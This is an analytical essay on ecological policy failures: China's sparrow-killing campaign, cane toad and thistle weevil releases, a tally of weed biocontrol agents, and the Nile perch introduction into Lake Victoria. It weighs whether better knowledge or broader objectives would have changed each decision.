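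Foreign experience was mixed too. Americans had imported sparrows from the 1850s to eat caterpillars, and Boston put up a monument to them. But in 1889, after examining the stomachs of sparrows from across the country, the US Department of Agriculture recommended exterminating them. Sparrows were newcomers to the United States and were driving out native species that ate more insects. German authorities had required every citizen to hand in a number of sparrow heads for many years, and Geng describes a lasting surplus of sparrows there rather than a plague of insects.

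The warnings showed that nobody knew whether killing sparrows would increase or reduce the harvest, though they did not predict famine. The planners were capable of leaving such a question open, since the 1955 draft told people to eliminate sparrows "and other harmful birds" but said that whether to include crows needed further study.

### Why a planner who wanted only grain should have listened

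The campaign harmed the grain supply, which the government was trying to increase. With an accurate model, the government would have left the sparrows alone, so the case easily passes the better-knowledge test. A wider objective would have made little difference. Even a government that cared far more about hungry villagers would have gone ahead if it believed that killing sparrows would increase the food supply. Concern for the sparrows themselves might have stopped it, but only if that concern outweighed the grain officials expected to save.

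A rough calculation shows how probable the warnings had to be to justify calling off the campaign. At 4.5 kg a bird, killing two billion sparrows would save 9 million metric tons of grain a year, or 27 million over three years, if insects made no difference. Frank and colleagues happen to estimate that the campaign caused the loss of the same amount of grain. The expected gain is therefore 27(1 − *p*) − 27*p* million tons, where *p* is the probability that the warnings were right, and it is negative once *p* exceeds one half. The *People's Daily* estimated that a sparrow ate less, three liters or roughly 2 kg a year. On that figure, a probability of about 30% would have been enough to call off the campaign.

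Nobody knew in advance how large the loss might be, but even a planner who doubted the warnings had good reason to check them. At *p* = 0.3 and 4.5 kg a bird, killing the sparrows without checking has an expected gain of 10.8 million tons of grain. Checking first, and killing them only if the warnings proved wrong, has an expected gain of 18.9 million tons, which is 8.1 million more. Unlike in the river example, then, even a planner with the narrow objective of saving grain had a reason to investigate.

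A trial would also have been easier than at Flathead Lake. Sparrows mostly stay within two or three kilometers during the day, so people could have cleared them from a few counties, compared the next harvests with those in nearby counties, and let the birds spread back if the results were bad. Geng reports that in early 1956, two years before the national campaign, young people in Fuping county, in Shaanxi province, killed more than 77,000 sparrows in two days, and that others in the northwest killed over 230,000 in a week. These killings could have served as a trial, but there is no sign that the government checked what happened to insects or crops in those places.

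Frank and colleagues accuse the government of ignoring scientists, but they also remark that the full effects of a large shock to an ecosystem are hard to foresee without trial and error. The two points are compatible. In 1956, no biologist could have calculated how much grain would be lost, but it was possible to see without that calculation that a bird that eats both crops and pests might be worth keeping. Zhu had asked for the research that could have settled the question. The difficulty of predicting the effects was a reason to run a trial before a national campaign.

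### Warnings that carried no weight

The government had heard the relevant facts about sparrows, but they did not change its beliefs enough to change its decision. "Missing knowledge" therefore needs qualifying as an explanation. Paying for more research would not have solved this problem, because the government could have ignored the new findings too.

Knowledge about sparrows did not reach the decision partly because disagreement had become dangerous. When China's zoologists discussed sparrows at a meeting in Qingdao in the autumn of 1956, many did not want to speak because Mao and the party leadership had decided on the campaign. A few still said that sparrows were not pests. The following January, the deputy education minister, Zhou Jianren, argued in the *Beijing Daily* that belief in a balance of nature weakened people's determination to transform nature. In that climate, the government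 could learn very little about sparrows from a biologist's silence or agreement.

A narrow objective may still have played some part. Geng notes that the campaign also trained the population in acting together, and Frank and colleagues blame "political expediency". Leaders who wanted a successful mass campaign for its own sake had a motive to disregard bad news about it. But they also wanted grain badly, and there is no evidence that they would knowingly have accepted a fifth of the grain shortfall for the campaign's sake. The political motive helps explain why their beliefs were wrong more than what they were willing to sacrifice.

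The leaders' response when they learned of the damage supports the same conclusion. In July 1959 Mao was still saying that sparrows had to go. On November 27, when the insect damage was plain, the Academy of Sciences sent him a cautious report on what sparrows eat. In it, the Academy wrote that scientists disagreed and that the balance of harm and benefit varied with place and season. Two days later Mao had the report circulated to a party meeting. In March 1960 he ordered an end to the killing, and bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues could find no formal confirmation.

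Much the same argument had failed in 1956. Geng concludes that the threat to grain output, rather than the biologists' objections, stopped the killing. The campaign was easy to stop, but a government that did not care about the harvest could have carried on, and this one stopped within about a year of the outbreaks. It had not come to value sparrows for themselves, since granary staff still had orders to drive out or kill any that got in.

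The government took longer to change the procurement quotas, adjusting them to the lost harvests only in 1961, after the worst year of deaths. By then, other failures besides the mistake about birds were also to blame. According to Frank and colleagues, a series of such failures led China's leaders, after 1978, to try out policies gradually before imposing them nationwide.

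## Cane toads and the thistle weevil: one release without tests, one after them

China's leaders could end the killing of sparrows by telling people to stop. *Biological control*, which means releasing a living enemy of a pest or weed to reduce it, can't be stopped by an order because it relies on animals that breed and spread by themselves. Farmers get free protection every year if the release works, but they usually can't undo it if it goes wrong, so most of the useful checking has to come beforehand.

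In 1935 Queensland's sugar researchers released cane toads to control beetles without first finding out whether the toads would eat them. In 1968 agricultural scientists released a European weevil to control imported thistles in North America, after testing for several years what it would eat. Both animals harmed native species.

### Eleven weeks from Honolulu to the cane fields

Queensland's cane growers began to suffer serious losses in the 1880s to white grubs, the larvae of native beetles, which eat the roots of the cane. Under pressure from growers, the state set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900, and by 1935 its entomologists had been studying the beetles for about 25 years. They had worked out the life cycles of several species and tested insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and native insects. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*,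 some of these methods showed promise but cost too much, and others did not work.

The toad looked like a cheap solution. It comes from Central and South America, and sugar planters had already carried it around the Caribbean. At a sugar industry congress in Puerto Rico in 1932, Raquel Dexter presented a paper on its use against beetles there. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist from Hawaii, took toads home, and Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau reported favorably on them. On the night of June 1, 1935, Pemberton and the bureau's Reginald Mungomery caught 102 toads on lawns in the suburbs of Honolulu, and 101 survived the voyage, according to the Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad*. The toads reached an experimental farm near Gordonvale, in the far north of Queensland, on June 22, and laid eggs on July 1. On August 19, Mungomery and an assistant released 2,400 toads nearby.

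The bureau had abandoned its usual caution. The historian Peter Griggs, whom PestSmart quotes, found no evidence that the bureau's entomologists had tested whether toads ate cane beetles. Nobody had studied what the toads might do to the environment either, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*.

People recognised in 1935 that cane toads might struggle to catch Queensland's greyback beetle, though the story is often told as a joke about scientists who forgot that beetles can fly. Nigel Turvey comes close to that version in Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*, describing a plan for earthbound toads to eat airborne beetles. *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012) reprints a Queensland newspaper article from 1935 that explains the problem. In Puerto Rico the beetles feed in trees at night and return to the soil each morning, so toads can catch them on both trips.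 The greyback emerges from the soil, spends about two weeks in the trees, and only then comes back down to lay its eggs, so toads would have far fewer chances to catch it. The journalist wrote that only "further observation when the toad has established itself in numbers" could settle whether the toads would succeed, which meant the release itself would be the test.

### Froggatt's objection and the ten-month ban

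On the way home from a congress in Brisbane that September, Pemberton met a friend, Walter Froggatt, in Sydney and spoke warmly of the toads. Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, was alarmed. In a paper published in 1936, he warned that the toad had no enemies, ate anything and bred all year, and "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Settlers had introduced rabbits and prickly pear cactus to Australia, and both had overrun large areas.

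Froggatt lobbied the federal Department of Health, which banned further releases. Historians usually date the ban to December 1935, but Miller reprints a November 29 newspaper report of canegrowers' organizations protesting against it. They complained that the authorities had let the toads into the country without objecting and people had spent much time and money on them. The bureau alerted Queensland's agriculture minister, who went to the premier, and the premier went to the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. Lyons overruled the health department in September 1936, and the bureau released toads throughout Queensland's sugar districts.

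Most scientists who expressed a view sided with the sugar industry. Turvey lists Australia's national science agency among the toad's supporters, along with the sugar researchers. Other scientists called Froggatt, an old entomologist, "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of incurable bias. Australian biologists did not have to fear the consequences of speaking up, as China's zoologists did in 1956, and most thought Froggatt was wrong.

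Mungomery knew the general danger of biological control. In 1934, the year before the trip to Honolulu, he wrote that it had failed many times and that "a false step may have most disastrous" consequences for the balance of nature (Shine and Phillips 2015, *Unwelcome and unpredictable*).

### No more sugar than before

For 85 years nobody measured whether the toads had helped the sugar industry. *A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020) then examined historical records of sugar production and found no significant increase after the releases. *Debunking myths about cane toad impact*, on the research group's website Cane Toads in Oz, describes an analysis of cane yields in the years around the releases that showed no sign of a rise.

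The toads presumably ate some beetles when the beetles came down to lay eggs, but Shine and colleagues suggest that they also helped the beetles by killing their predators. Toads eat ants, and some native ants prey on the beetles. Goannas, which are large monitor lizards, also eat cane beetles, and many died from trying to eat the toads. The toads probably also increased the number of native rats, which eat sugar cane. The rats can eat toads without harm, and they had fewer goannas hunting them.

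These explanations are plausible but much less certain than the lack of an increase in sugar production. Production figures alone can't show whether ants, goannas or rats made the difference, and the lack of an increase doesn't mean production fell. Changes in weather and farming could also have hidden a small benefit from the toads. Still, the people with the best reason to notice a large benefit did not report one for long. In 1947 the bureau's director, evidently the same Arthur Bell who had recommended the toads, said they had done well against another pest, the beetle borer, but had "not been of much use" against cane beetles. In 1950 the bureau published a history of its first half-century, and Mungomery's chapter on insect research did not mention the toads.

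### Forty years without a wildlife survey

The toads harmed wildlife mainly by poisoning predators, Shine concludes in *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia*. Australia has no native toads, so its predators had no experience of toad poison, and many died after biting a toad. Goannas, several kinds of snake, crocodiles and quolls (spotted marsupial carnivores) all declined.

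Froggatt had instead warned in his 1936 paper that toads would eat the eggs and chicks of all ground-nesting birds. *How many of Australia's ground-nesting birds are likely to be at risk* (Beckmann and Shine, 2012) identified 80 such species living alongside toads, but found only 12 reports worldwide of toads eating birds or eggs or taking over nests. The one serious exception is the rainbow bee-eater, which nests in burrows. In a study in southeast Queensland, toads caused a third of its nesting attempts to fail. Otherwise the effect on birds seems slight, and some may even have benefited at first because the goannas that raided their nests were dying. Froggatt was right that the toad would become a pest but mostly wrong about how. A government that had investigated only his prediction about birds might have been reassured.

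Mungomery and the others knew that the toads were poisonous, and they took care to avoid the poison glands when they caught them on the lawns of Honolulu. They presumably also knew that Australia had no toads. Yet nobody seems to have inferred that Australian predators might be vulnerable to the poison. A test with a few captive snakes and goannas could have shown this during the eight weeks that the toads spent at the farm.

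The first survey of the damage appeared 40 years after the release, when Mike Archer and Jeanette Covacevich of the Queensland Museum published *The distribution of the cane toad, Bufo marinus, in Australia* (1975). CSIRO first studied the toads' effects on northern wildlife about 20 years after that. By then the losses were hard to measure because there were no detailed counts from before the toads arrived. The research group behind Cane Toads in Oz says that toads are not known to have driven any Australian species extinct, and that many predators become common again some decades after toads reach an area. Some predators learn to avoid toads. Red-bellied black snakes that were born reluctant to eat toads, or with some resistance to the poison, survived and passed these traits on. But toads now occupy more than a million square kilometers, and they were still moving west by an estimated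 40 to 60 km a year when the National Museum described their spread.

### Only half of the missing knowledge would have mattered

Let *B* be the value of the sugar that successful toads would save, and *q* the chance that they succeed. Let *H* be the harm to wildlife, *p* the chance that it happens, and *w* the weight that the planners give it. If we ignore the small cost of the project, releasing the toads looks worthwhile when

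*qB* > *wpH*

Accurate knowledge about beetles would have brought *q* close to zero, so even planners who cared only about sugar would have had no reason to fetch toads from Honolulu. The toad case therefore passes the better-knowledge test, though less dramatically than the shrimp or sparrow cases, because the growers mostly missed a gain rather than losing what they had.

Accurate knowledge about wildlife would have raised *p* to 1, which changes nothing if *w* is zero. An accurate model would have protected Australia's wildlife only because it would also have shown that the toads did not control the beetles. Had the toads been good at eating beetles, a perfect forecast of dead snakes and goannas might well have made no difference. In the same 1947 interview, Bell counted one of the main harms as a benefit, praising the toad as a snake killer whose "most unsuspected virtue" was to have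 reduced the snake population considerably, generally dying itself in the process.

Other officials thought similarly. Before the toads arrived, a newspaper reported that they posed little risk to the insects that help cane growers, because those insects are mostly active by day and toads feed at night. Later the agriculture department kept toads and hens in the same pen for long periods and announced that poultry were safe. It also answered complaints about dogs, cattle and drinking water. There is no sign that it investigated the effect on native predators, as it did for animals people owned.

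Overconfidence from earlier successes is the more likely reason the bureau never tested the toads on beetles. A narrow objective does not explain it, since the information was valuable to anyone who wanted sugar. The toads had a good reputation in Puerto Rico and Hawaii, and in 1926 Australia had released an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis*, that destroyed prickly pear on a very large scale. The National Museum of Australia reports Griggs's suggestion that the moth's success may have led the bureau to try toads. As at Flathead Lake, people copied a success without checking that the same conditions held.

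The result of the wider-objective test is less certain. In June 1935 most experts thought the toads harmless, so even planners who cared about native animals might have gone ahead. But as at Flathead Lake, waiting would only have delayed the benefit, so even a modest concern for wildlife should have justified keeping the toads penned for one beetle season. By September 1936 the planners had also heard Froggatt's warning, but thousands of toads were already loose, and keeping the ban might only have slowed their spread.

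Queensland's officials had no means of removing the toads, so their later inaction is weak evidence of what they valued. They could have admitted the mistake without much harm except to their reputations, but in the late 1940s the agriculture department was still telling the public that toads had greatly improved the beetle situation.

### Testing what an insect will eat

A toad will eat almost any animal it can swallow. Scientists who release insects to control weeds look instead for specialists that would starve on most other plants. They check with *host-specificity tests*, offering the insect a range of plants and recording where the adults feed and lay eggs and how well the larvae grow. A *choice test* offers several plants at once, and a *no-choice test* offers only one.

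The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* lays its eggs on the flower heads of thistles, and its larvae destroy the developing seeds. Its main target in North America was musk thistle, a Eurasian weed of grazing land. The entomologist Helmut Zwölfer studied the weevil in Europe during the 1960s and reported that it lived only on true thistles. It strongly preferred musk thistle and other *Carduus* species, but would also accept many *Cirsium* thistles, less readily. North America has no native *Carduus* species but dozens of native *Cirsium* species.

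Zwölfer's findings were enough to alarm anyone who cared about native thistles. Gassmann and Louda (2001), in *Rhinocyllus conicus*, reviewed the published data from before the release and the three decades after it. They found that the weevil could feed and develop on several *Cirsium* species, two of them North American, so its later spread to native thistles was "predictable, if not predicted". Yet native thistles were not a major part of the testing. Nobody did the studies needed to estimate how heavily the weevil would feed on them, and scientists inferred from its preferences that it would eat little.

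Scientists took early results after the release as support for the same conclusion. In Montana in the late 1970s, the weevil had laid eggs on 98–99% of musk thistles and on 22–41% of the native wavyleaf thistles growing among them. In a small Canadian test, larvae died 20 times as often on a native thistle as on musk thistle, and the adults that emerged were 5.8% lighter. In 1984 Zwölfer and Peter Harris published these findings with the earlier ones and judged it unlikely that the weevil would adopt a native thistle as a "prime host". The title of their article called the weevil a successful agent against musk thistle, but someone who valued wavyleaf thistle might have paid more attention to the eggs on up to 41% of those plants.

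### How the weevil damaged a plant it did not prefer

Surveys in California in the 1980s found the weevil on native thistles. In 1997 Svata Louda and three colleagues reported in *Science* that it was attacking several native species in nature reserves and two national parks in the central United States. The best-documented case is Platte thistle, which grows in the Sand Hills prairie of Nebraska. Its seed production fell significantly, and its density in monitored plots later dropped sharply. A native fly that feeds in the same flower heads seems to have declined too. By 2002 researchers had found the weevil on about a third of the native *Cirsium* species they examined.

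One explanation was that the weevil had evolved a taste for native plants. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, repeated the original kinds of test on weevils whose ancestors had lived in North America for 28 generations. In each of 32 cages, they placed one branch of musk thistle and one of Platte thistle, matched for number and size of flower heads, added two mating pairs of weevils, and counted the eggs on the third morning. In a second experiment, they tied mesh bags around flower heads in the field, let weevils lay eggs inside, and weighed the larvae and new adults.

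The weevils still preferred musk thistle:

| | Musk thistle | Platte thistle |
|---|---|---|
| Cages in which weevils laid eggs on this plant | 93% | 68% |
| Number of eggs | Significantly higher | Lower |
| Weight of larvae at six weeks | Significantly higher | Lower |
| Weight of new adults | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The comparison with the 1960s is indirect, because the original tests did not include Platte thistle. Larvae on Platte thistle grew better if their parents came from that plant rather than from musk thistle, which hints at some change. But the order of preference was the same as in Zwölfer's day, so a change in preference could not explain the damage.

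Arnett and Louda offer a simpler explanation: musk thistle does not grow alongside Platte thistle in the Sand Hills. Suppose a weevil lays nine eggs in ten on musk thistle when it can choose between the two plants. Where only Platte thistle grows, it will lay all ten there. They point out that the same thing could happen wherever biological control succeeds, because as the weed becomes scarce, the insects have less of their preferred food and native plants become more vulnerable.

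Scientists could have predicted from the original tests that the weevil would accept native thistles, but not how much damage it would do. Choice tests measure which plant the weevil prefers, but the damage depended on what it would do without that plant. Arnett and Louda recommend adding no-choice tests and studying where and when the native plants flower, since Platte thistle flowers when the weevil lays its eggs.

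### A test program built around crops

The gap in the weevil's testing came from the testers' objective rather than carelessness. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, explain that in the 1960s the overriding concern was to clear economically important thistles from rangeland. People valued crops far more than native thistles, and the tests established that the weevil was safe for crops. Given that objective, a study of how badly the weevil would damage Platte thistle had little value.

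A better model would probably not have stopped the weevil's release, given the objective at the time. The weevil attacked musk thistle and spared crops, and the other plants it harmed had little or no weight in that objective. In the inequality above, *q* was close to zero for the toad but high for the weevil, so only the right-hand side could have changed the decision to release the weevil.

I would be going too far to set *w* at exactly zero, though.

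Scientists argued that the weevil would do little harm to native thistles, which would have been unnecessary if nobody cared about those plants. If planners gave the plants a little weight, an accurate estimate of the damage might have changed their decision, but they would have had little reason to pay for the research.

Giving native thistles substantial weight would have changed the decision more reliably, even with what was known in 1968. Planners knew that the weevil accepted native thistles but not how much it would eat. That uncertainty might not have led them to cancel the release at once, but it would have given them good reason to order more tests first. Gassmann and Louda conclude that the existing data were enough to justify such tests. The narrow objective therefore caused harm mainly by limiting which questions scientists studied.

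Scientists' actions after the release support this reading. The egg counts from Montana were available within about ten years, and the experts who summarized them in 1984 treated them as reassuring. As with the toads, nobody could have removed the weevil by then, but studying the damage would have been fairly cheap, and nobody measured it until the 1990s.

### Four harmful agents out of 512

Toads and thistle weevils are famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often biological control does. Suckling and Sforza counted 512 agents (mostly insects, with some mites and diseases) that people had released against weeds by May 2012. They rated the recorded damage to plants other than the target:

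| Worst recorded effect on other plants | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal: occasional feeding | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor: damage from which plants recover | 6 | 1.2% |
| Moderate to massive: plant populations suffer | 4 | 0.8% |

More than 99% of the agents therefore had no known significant effect on other plants. Three of the four exceptions are thistle weevils, including *Rhinocyllus*. The fourth and worst is *Cactoblastis*, the moth whose success in Australia had encouraged the release of the toads. People later introduced it to the Caribbean, and it spread from there to Florida, where it threatens a rare native cactus.

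The benefits are less consistent than the safety record. Suckling and Sforza cite estimates that about 61% of weed-control agents establish themselves and 32% control the weed. In New Zealand, 24% brought some clear benefit. But the successes can be very valuable. The major American programs of the 20th century saved more than $180 million a year after research costs, mainly in herbicide spending.

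An agent that dies out can't do much harm, so perhaps the share of harmful agents should count only those that became established. At an establishment rate of 61%, that is about 312 of the 512 agents, and the four harmful ones are 1.3% of them. The more serious objection is that people rarely looked for harm. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programs did no proper follow-up, but argue that researchers would probably have noticed a plant population in decline.

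That confidence seems too high. Louda's team could measure the decline of Platte thistle because they had data from before the weevil arrived, which nobody had for most native plants. Takahashi, Louda and colleagues (2009), in *Occurrence of Trichosirocalus horridus*, note that the evidence against *Rhinocyllus* and another thistle weevil, *Larinus planus*, came from chance observations, not planned monitoring. In 2004, also by chance, they noticed a third weevil feeding on native tall thistle in Nebraska. That weevil had been introduced to the United States 30 years earlier, but there was no record of its release in Nebraska. They found adults at least as often on the native plant as on a Eurasian thistle nearby.

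Even so, there would have to be very many unseen cases to overturn the general conclusion. If researchers had noticed only one seriously harmful agent in four, the true number would be 16, or about 5% of those that became established. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how bad the worst cases are, which a count of agents doesn't measure. *Rhinocyllus* counts as one agent, but Suckling and Sforza think it is likely to attack some of about 28 native thistle species.

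The 99% figure also excludes indirect effects, which Suckling and Sforza assessed separately and found harder to judge. They list four possible cases of at least moderate harm and regard two as hypothetical. In one of the better-supported cases, a beetle cleared St. John's wort from rangeland and other weeds took its place. Most of the harm cane toads did to sugar growers was also indirect, if Shine and colleagues are right. The toads are not among the 512 agents because the review covers only weed control, so its results are not evidence that releasing a predator that eats almost anything is safe.

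### Better tests or different rules?

Suckling and Sforza say that regulators would not permit *Rhinocyllus* today. They credit both improved science and "wider values", but the two would have affected the decisions of the 1960s differently.

For the worst cases, values seem to have been the bigger obstacle. Suckling and Sforza rate the harm from both *Rhinocyllus* and *Cactoblastis* as predictable, and all the serious damage they found was to close relatives of the target weed. A regulator could have avoided much of it with a simple rule against releasing an insect where it will accept native relatives of the weed. Zwölfer's test was good enough for such a rule, but someone had to think that a native thistle was worth protecting. When people introduced *Cactoblastis* to the Caribbean in the 1950s, the native cacti there were themselves regarded as weeds.

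Valuing native plants was not always enough to protect them, as the weevil *Larinus planus* shows. It had reached North America by accident, and before people spread it to western states to control Canada thistle, a researcher tested it on native thistles. It preferred Canada thistle, and in 1990 the researcher predicted that it would feed on the others only occasionally. Around release sites in Colorado, it later reduced the seeds of the native Tracy's thistle by 58%. Although the tests included native plants, the researcher wrongly inferred the scale of the damage from the insect's preferences, as scientists had done with *Rhinocyllus*.

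Strict reliance on laboratory tests, however, would have kept out some agents that turned out to be both safe and effective, because insects in cages usually accept more plants than they use in the field. Arnett and Louda criticized scientists for declaring a weevil safe in the 1990s after it had laid eggs on native relatives of its target, purple loosestrife. That weevil is not among the four that Suckling and Sforza later found to have done serious harm. Weeds also crowd out native plants, so refusing a good agent can harm the species a regulator wants to protect.

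It is too early to say how much safer recent releases are. The latest release that Suckling and Sforza link to moderate or worse harm was in 1988, 24 years before their literature search ended. But 29 years passed between the release of *Rhinocyllus* and the report in *Science*, so some of the apparent improvement may only reflect that there has been less time to detect harm from recent releases.

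There is clearer evidence that regulators now act on different priorities. New Zealand's regulator assesses new organisms under a 1996 law and considers their adverse effects as well as their benefits. In the United States, scientists released a beetle against saltcedar, an invasive shrub in which an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, nests. As the shrubs declined, the government stopped people from moving the beetle between states. Suckling and Sforza found no reported evidence that the loss of leaves had made nests fail, but this time the government gave the bird enough weight to act on a well-founded suspicion of harm.

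## Nile perch in Lake Victoria: the goal was reached and hundreds of species were not counted

Like the thistle weevil, the Nile perch did what the people who released it wanted. This predatory fish grows up to two meters long and is native to the Nile and to lakes such as Albert and Turkana. In the 1950s and early 1960s, fisheries officials in British East Africa put it into Lake Victoria, Africa's largest lake, which Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania share. By 1989 the lake's annual fish catch had grown fivefold. Meanwhile, a large share of the lake's several hundred species of small cichlid fish, nearly all found nowhere else, had disappeared or become very rare.

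### A predator to turn "trash fish" into food

Most of the fish in the lake were haplochromines, a group of small, bony cichlids. Local fishermen used them widely, but British officials called them "trash fish" and never found a commercial use for them. Some people suggested making them into fertilizer. Others wanted to exterminate them because some haplochromines ate young tilapia, the larger cichlids that supported the commercial fishery.

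A big predator offered a way to use the haplochromines, because the perch would eat them and people would eat the perch. In *The Origins of the Nile Perch in Lake Victoria*, Pringle (2005) used colonial archives and interviews to reconstruct how the plan went ahead. Its main backers in the 1950s were two men in the Uganda Game and Fisheries Department. Bruce Kinloch, the chief game warden, was a keen angler who wanted to spread a good sport fish. Don Rhodes, his chief fisheries officer, wanted to improve ordinary people's lives and, according to a contemporary, thought almost anything that might do so was justified.

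Scientists at the East African Fisheries Research Organization, a government laboratory at Jinja in Uganda, opposed them. A 1950 law also made it an offence for anyone except the laboratory and the lake's own fisheries service to put new species into the lake. But the department had sole control of the Nile below the new Owen Falls Dam, and of Lake Kyoga further downstream. In 1955 its staff put 47 perch into the river below the dam and 100 into Lake Kyoga, while colleagues were still arguing about Lake Victoria.

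In 1960 fishermen began catching Nile perch in Lake Victoria itself. The department's officials always maintained that the fish had swum up through the dam's turbines, which many scientists found implausible. In 1978 a former employee, John Ofulla Amaras, wrote to a newspaper that he and others had stocked the lake in August 1954 on a senior officer's orders. Another man he named confirmed to Pringle that they had done it, but in 1955. Kinloch and Rhodes each denied personally releasing the fish. Pringle thinks the evidence strongly suggests a secret release but doubts anyone will ever prove it.

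Once the perch were in the lake, nobody objected when Rhodes proposed adding more. Officials had released 339 at Entebbe by November 1963. These open releases may have mattered more than the secret one, because the few fish released secretly could easily have died out.

### Five times the catch

For about twenty years the plan seemed to have flopped. Then, in the second half of the 1970s, perch numbers exploded. Pringle (2005), in *The Nile Perch in Lake Victoria*, gives figures for the whole lake, and Ogutu-Ohwayo (1989), in *The Purpose, Costs and Benefits of Fish Introductions*, gives them for the Kenyan part:

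| | Before the boom | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual catch, whole lake | About 100,000 tons (early 1970s) | About 500,000 tons (1989) |
| Value when landed, in 1989 dollars | About $17 million | Over $80 million |
| Annual catch, Kenyan waters | 20,000 tons | 90,000 tons |
| Haplochromines and the perch that replaced them, Kenyan waters | 6,000 tons of haplochromines | About 50,000 tons of perch |

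A ton of fish was worth about $170 at the landing before the boom and $160 after it, so nearly all the gain came from catching more fish. Some of the extra catch was Nile tilapia, which officials had also introduced, and a native minnow that flourished once the cichlids that ate the same plankton were gone. Factories filleted the perch for export to Europe and Israel, and processing created 180,000 jobs in the 1980s. Pringle cites an estimate of $280 million for the net benefit to the three countries between 1975 and 1989.

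The perch benefited people around the lake unevenly. Several of the fifteen fishermen Pringle interviewed in Kenya and Uganda in 2003 said it had paid for school fees or solid houses, and one called it gold. But catching it took strong nets and preferably a motor, which poorer men could not afford, and boat owners earned two to four times as much as their hired crew. Women had long dominated the fish trade on shore, and many lost that income when factories took over the processing. The larger perch mostly went abroad, at prices that local families often could not match, while the factories sold the filleted carcasses back to the villages. Whether local people ended up eating less fish is disputed.

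The fishermen also missed the fish that had disappeared. They had used haplochromines to treat measles, and some thought they tasted better than perch. So the "trash fish" had been valuable to people the officials had not asked. Most of the men still ranked the perch above everything it had replaced, because it brought in money. Fifteen men who made their living from the new fishery cannot speak for everyone who lost by it, but their answers suggest that counting the local uses of cichlids would not have been enough to change the decision.

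### How many species, and what killed them

Nobody knows exactly how many species the lake lost, because many vanished before biologists described them. *The Fish Fauna of Lake Victoria during a Century of Human Induced Perturbations* (Witte et al., 2013) counts more than 500 haplochromine species that lived only in the lake. Pringle's archival study reports that the number roughly halved. Another common estimate, of about 200 species extinct or threatened, came from extending surveys of one bay, Tanzania's Mwanza Gulf, to the whole lake.

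The perch ate haplochromines but did not depend on them. In an earlier study, Ogutu-Ohwayo examined the stomachs of 5,502 perch from Lake Kyoga. By 1978–82 haplochromines had almost gone from that lake and made up little of the perch's diet. The perch had switched to shrimp, minnows, Nile tilapia and their own young. In a simple predator–prey model like the one for sparrows and insects, predators starve when their prey becomes scarce, and the prey then recovers. Because the perch had other food, the remaining haplochromines got much less relief from predation.

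Fishing also harmed the haplochromines, which can't withstand much of it. The females lay few eggs and carry them in their mouths, so catching a brooding female kills her young as well. Trawlers began fishing the Mwanza Gulf in 1973, and within six years they were catching less than half as many haplochromines for the same effort. A Leiden thesis, *Causes and effects of the Lake Victoria ecological revolution*, suggests that this decline also helped the perch, since haplochromines had been eating young perch and competing with them for food. But trawling alone can't explain why the haplochromines disappeared, because the last of them vanished from the gulf in 1987, a year after people had stopped fishing for them.

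The third possible cause is nutrients from farms and other sources. They feed algae, which use up the oxygen in deep water when they die and rot. Van Zwieten, Kolding and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Nile perch invasion in Lake Victoria* that murkier water and a lack of oxygen, triggered by a change in climate, killed off the haplochromines first, and that the perch took over because the haplochromines were gone.

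Regular trawl surveys of the gulf began only in 1978, too late to show whether the fish had declined before the perch arrived. Ngoepe et al. (2024), in *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, therefore looked for fossil fish teeth in two mud cores from the gulf, covering about 200 years. They found that haplochromines and tilapia had both begun to decline long before the perch arrived. This is good evidence that something else was already harming the fish. It is weaker evidence about extinctions, because the teeth identify only broad groups, and a group can lose half its numbers without losing any species. The mass disappearance in the gulf also came in 1987–88, after the perch boom.

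Evidence from other lakes suggests that the perch contributed to the losses. Haplochromines nearly vanished from Lake Kyoga after officials stocked it with perch, and about half the native fish species disappeared from the open water of Lake Nabugabo, a small lake near Lake Victoria, after perch were introduced there. In Lake Victoria, the perch most likely wiped out many species that fishing and dirty water had already weakened, though nobody yet knows how many would have survived without it.

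Heavy fishing has made perch fewer and smaller since about 1990, and Balirwa, Chapman and colleagues describe in *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin* how species that biologists had thought extinct began to reappear. The recovery has been uneven. By 2005 the Mwanza Gulf had more plankton-eating haplochromines than before the perch boom, but from eight species instead of twelve, and only one of some 30 species that ate fish or insects was still found there. The perch is now in trouble too, according to African Arguments' *Why Lake Victoria's "saviour fish" is now the one that needs saving*, and a fisherman on the lake's largest island told its reporter that tilapia had become very hard to find.

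### The scientists warned about the wrong loss

Warnings about the perch go back to 1929, when Michael Graham, who had led the first survey of the lake's fisheries, wrote that introducing a large predator without extensive research would be extremely dangerous. He was worried about the ngege, a native tilapia and the lake's most valuable fish. His colleague Barton Worthington suggested in 1932 that officials try the perch in Lake Nabugabo before considering Lake Victoria. Nobody ran the trial, and the Jinja laboratory did not begin studying the perch until 1959, partly for lack of money.

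Geoffrey Fryer, a scientist at Jinja, made the best-known objection in 1960. He said it was wishful thinking to expect the perch to eat haplochromines and leave the tilapia alone. He also pointed out that animals turn only a small part of their food into flesh, so a lake can produce much less predator than prey. Alec Anderson, an officer in the department, replied in *Further Observations Concerning the Proposed Introduction of Nile Perch into Lake Victoria* (1961). Its abstract sums up Fryer's fear as a danger to "the existing commercial fishery".

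So both sides were arguing about money, and Fryer turned out to be wrong about it. The native tilapia did collapse, partly because of overfishing and competition from Nile tilapia, but the new fishery was worth far more than the old one. Fryer was right about food chains, which limit how much a lake can produce, but people had been catching only a little of what Lake Victoria produced. If it takes ten tons of haplochromines to make one ton of perch, people still gain when they would have caught less than one of those ten tons.

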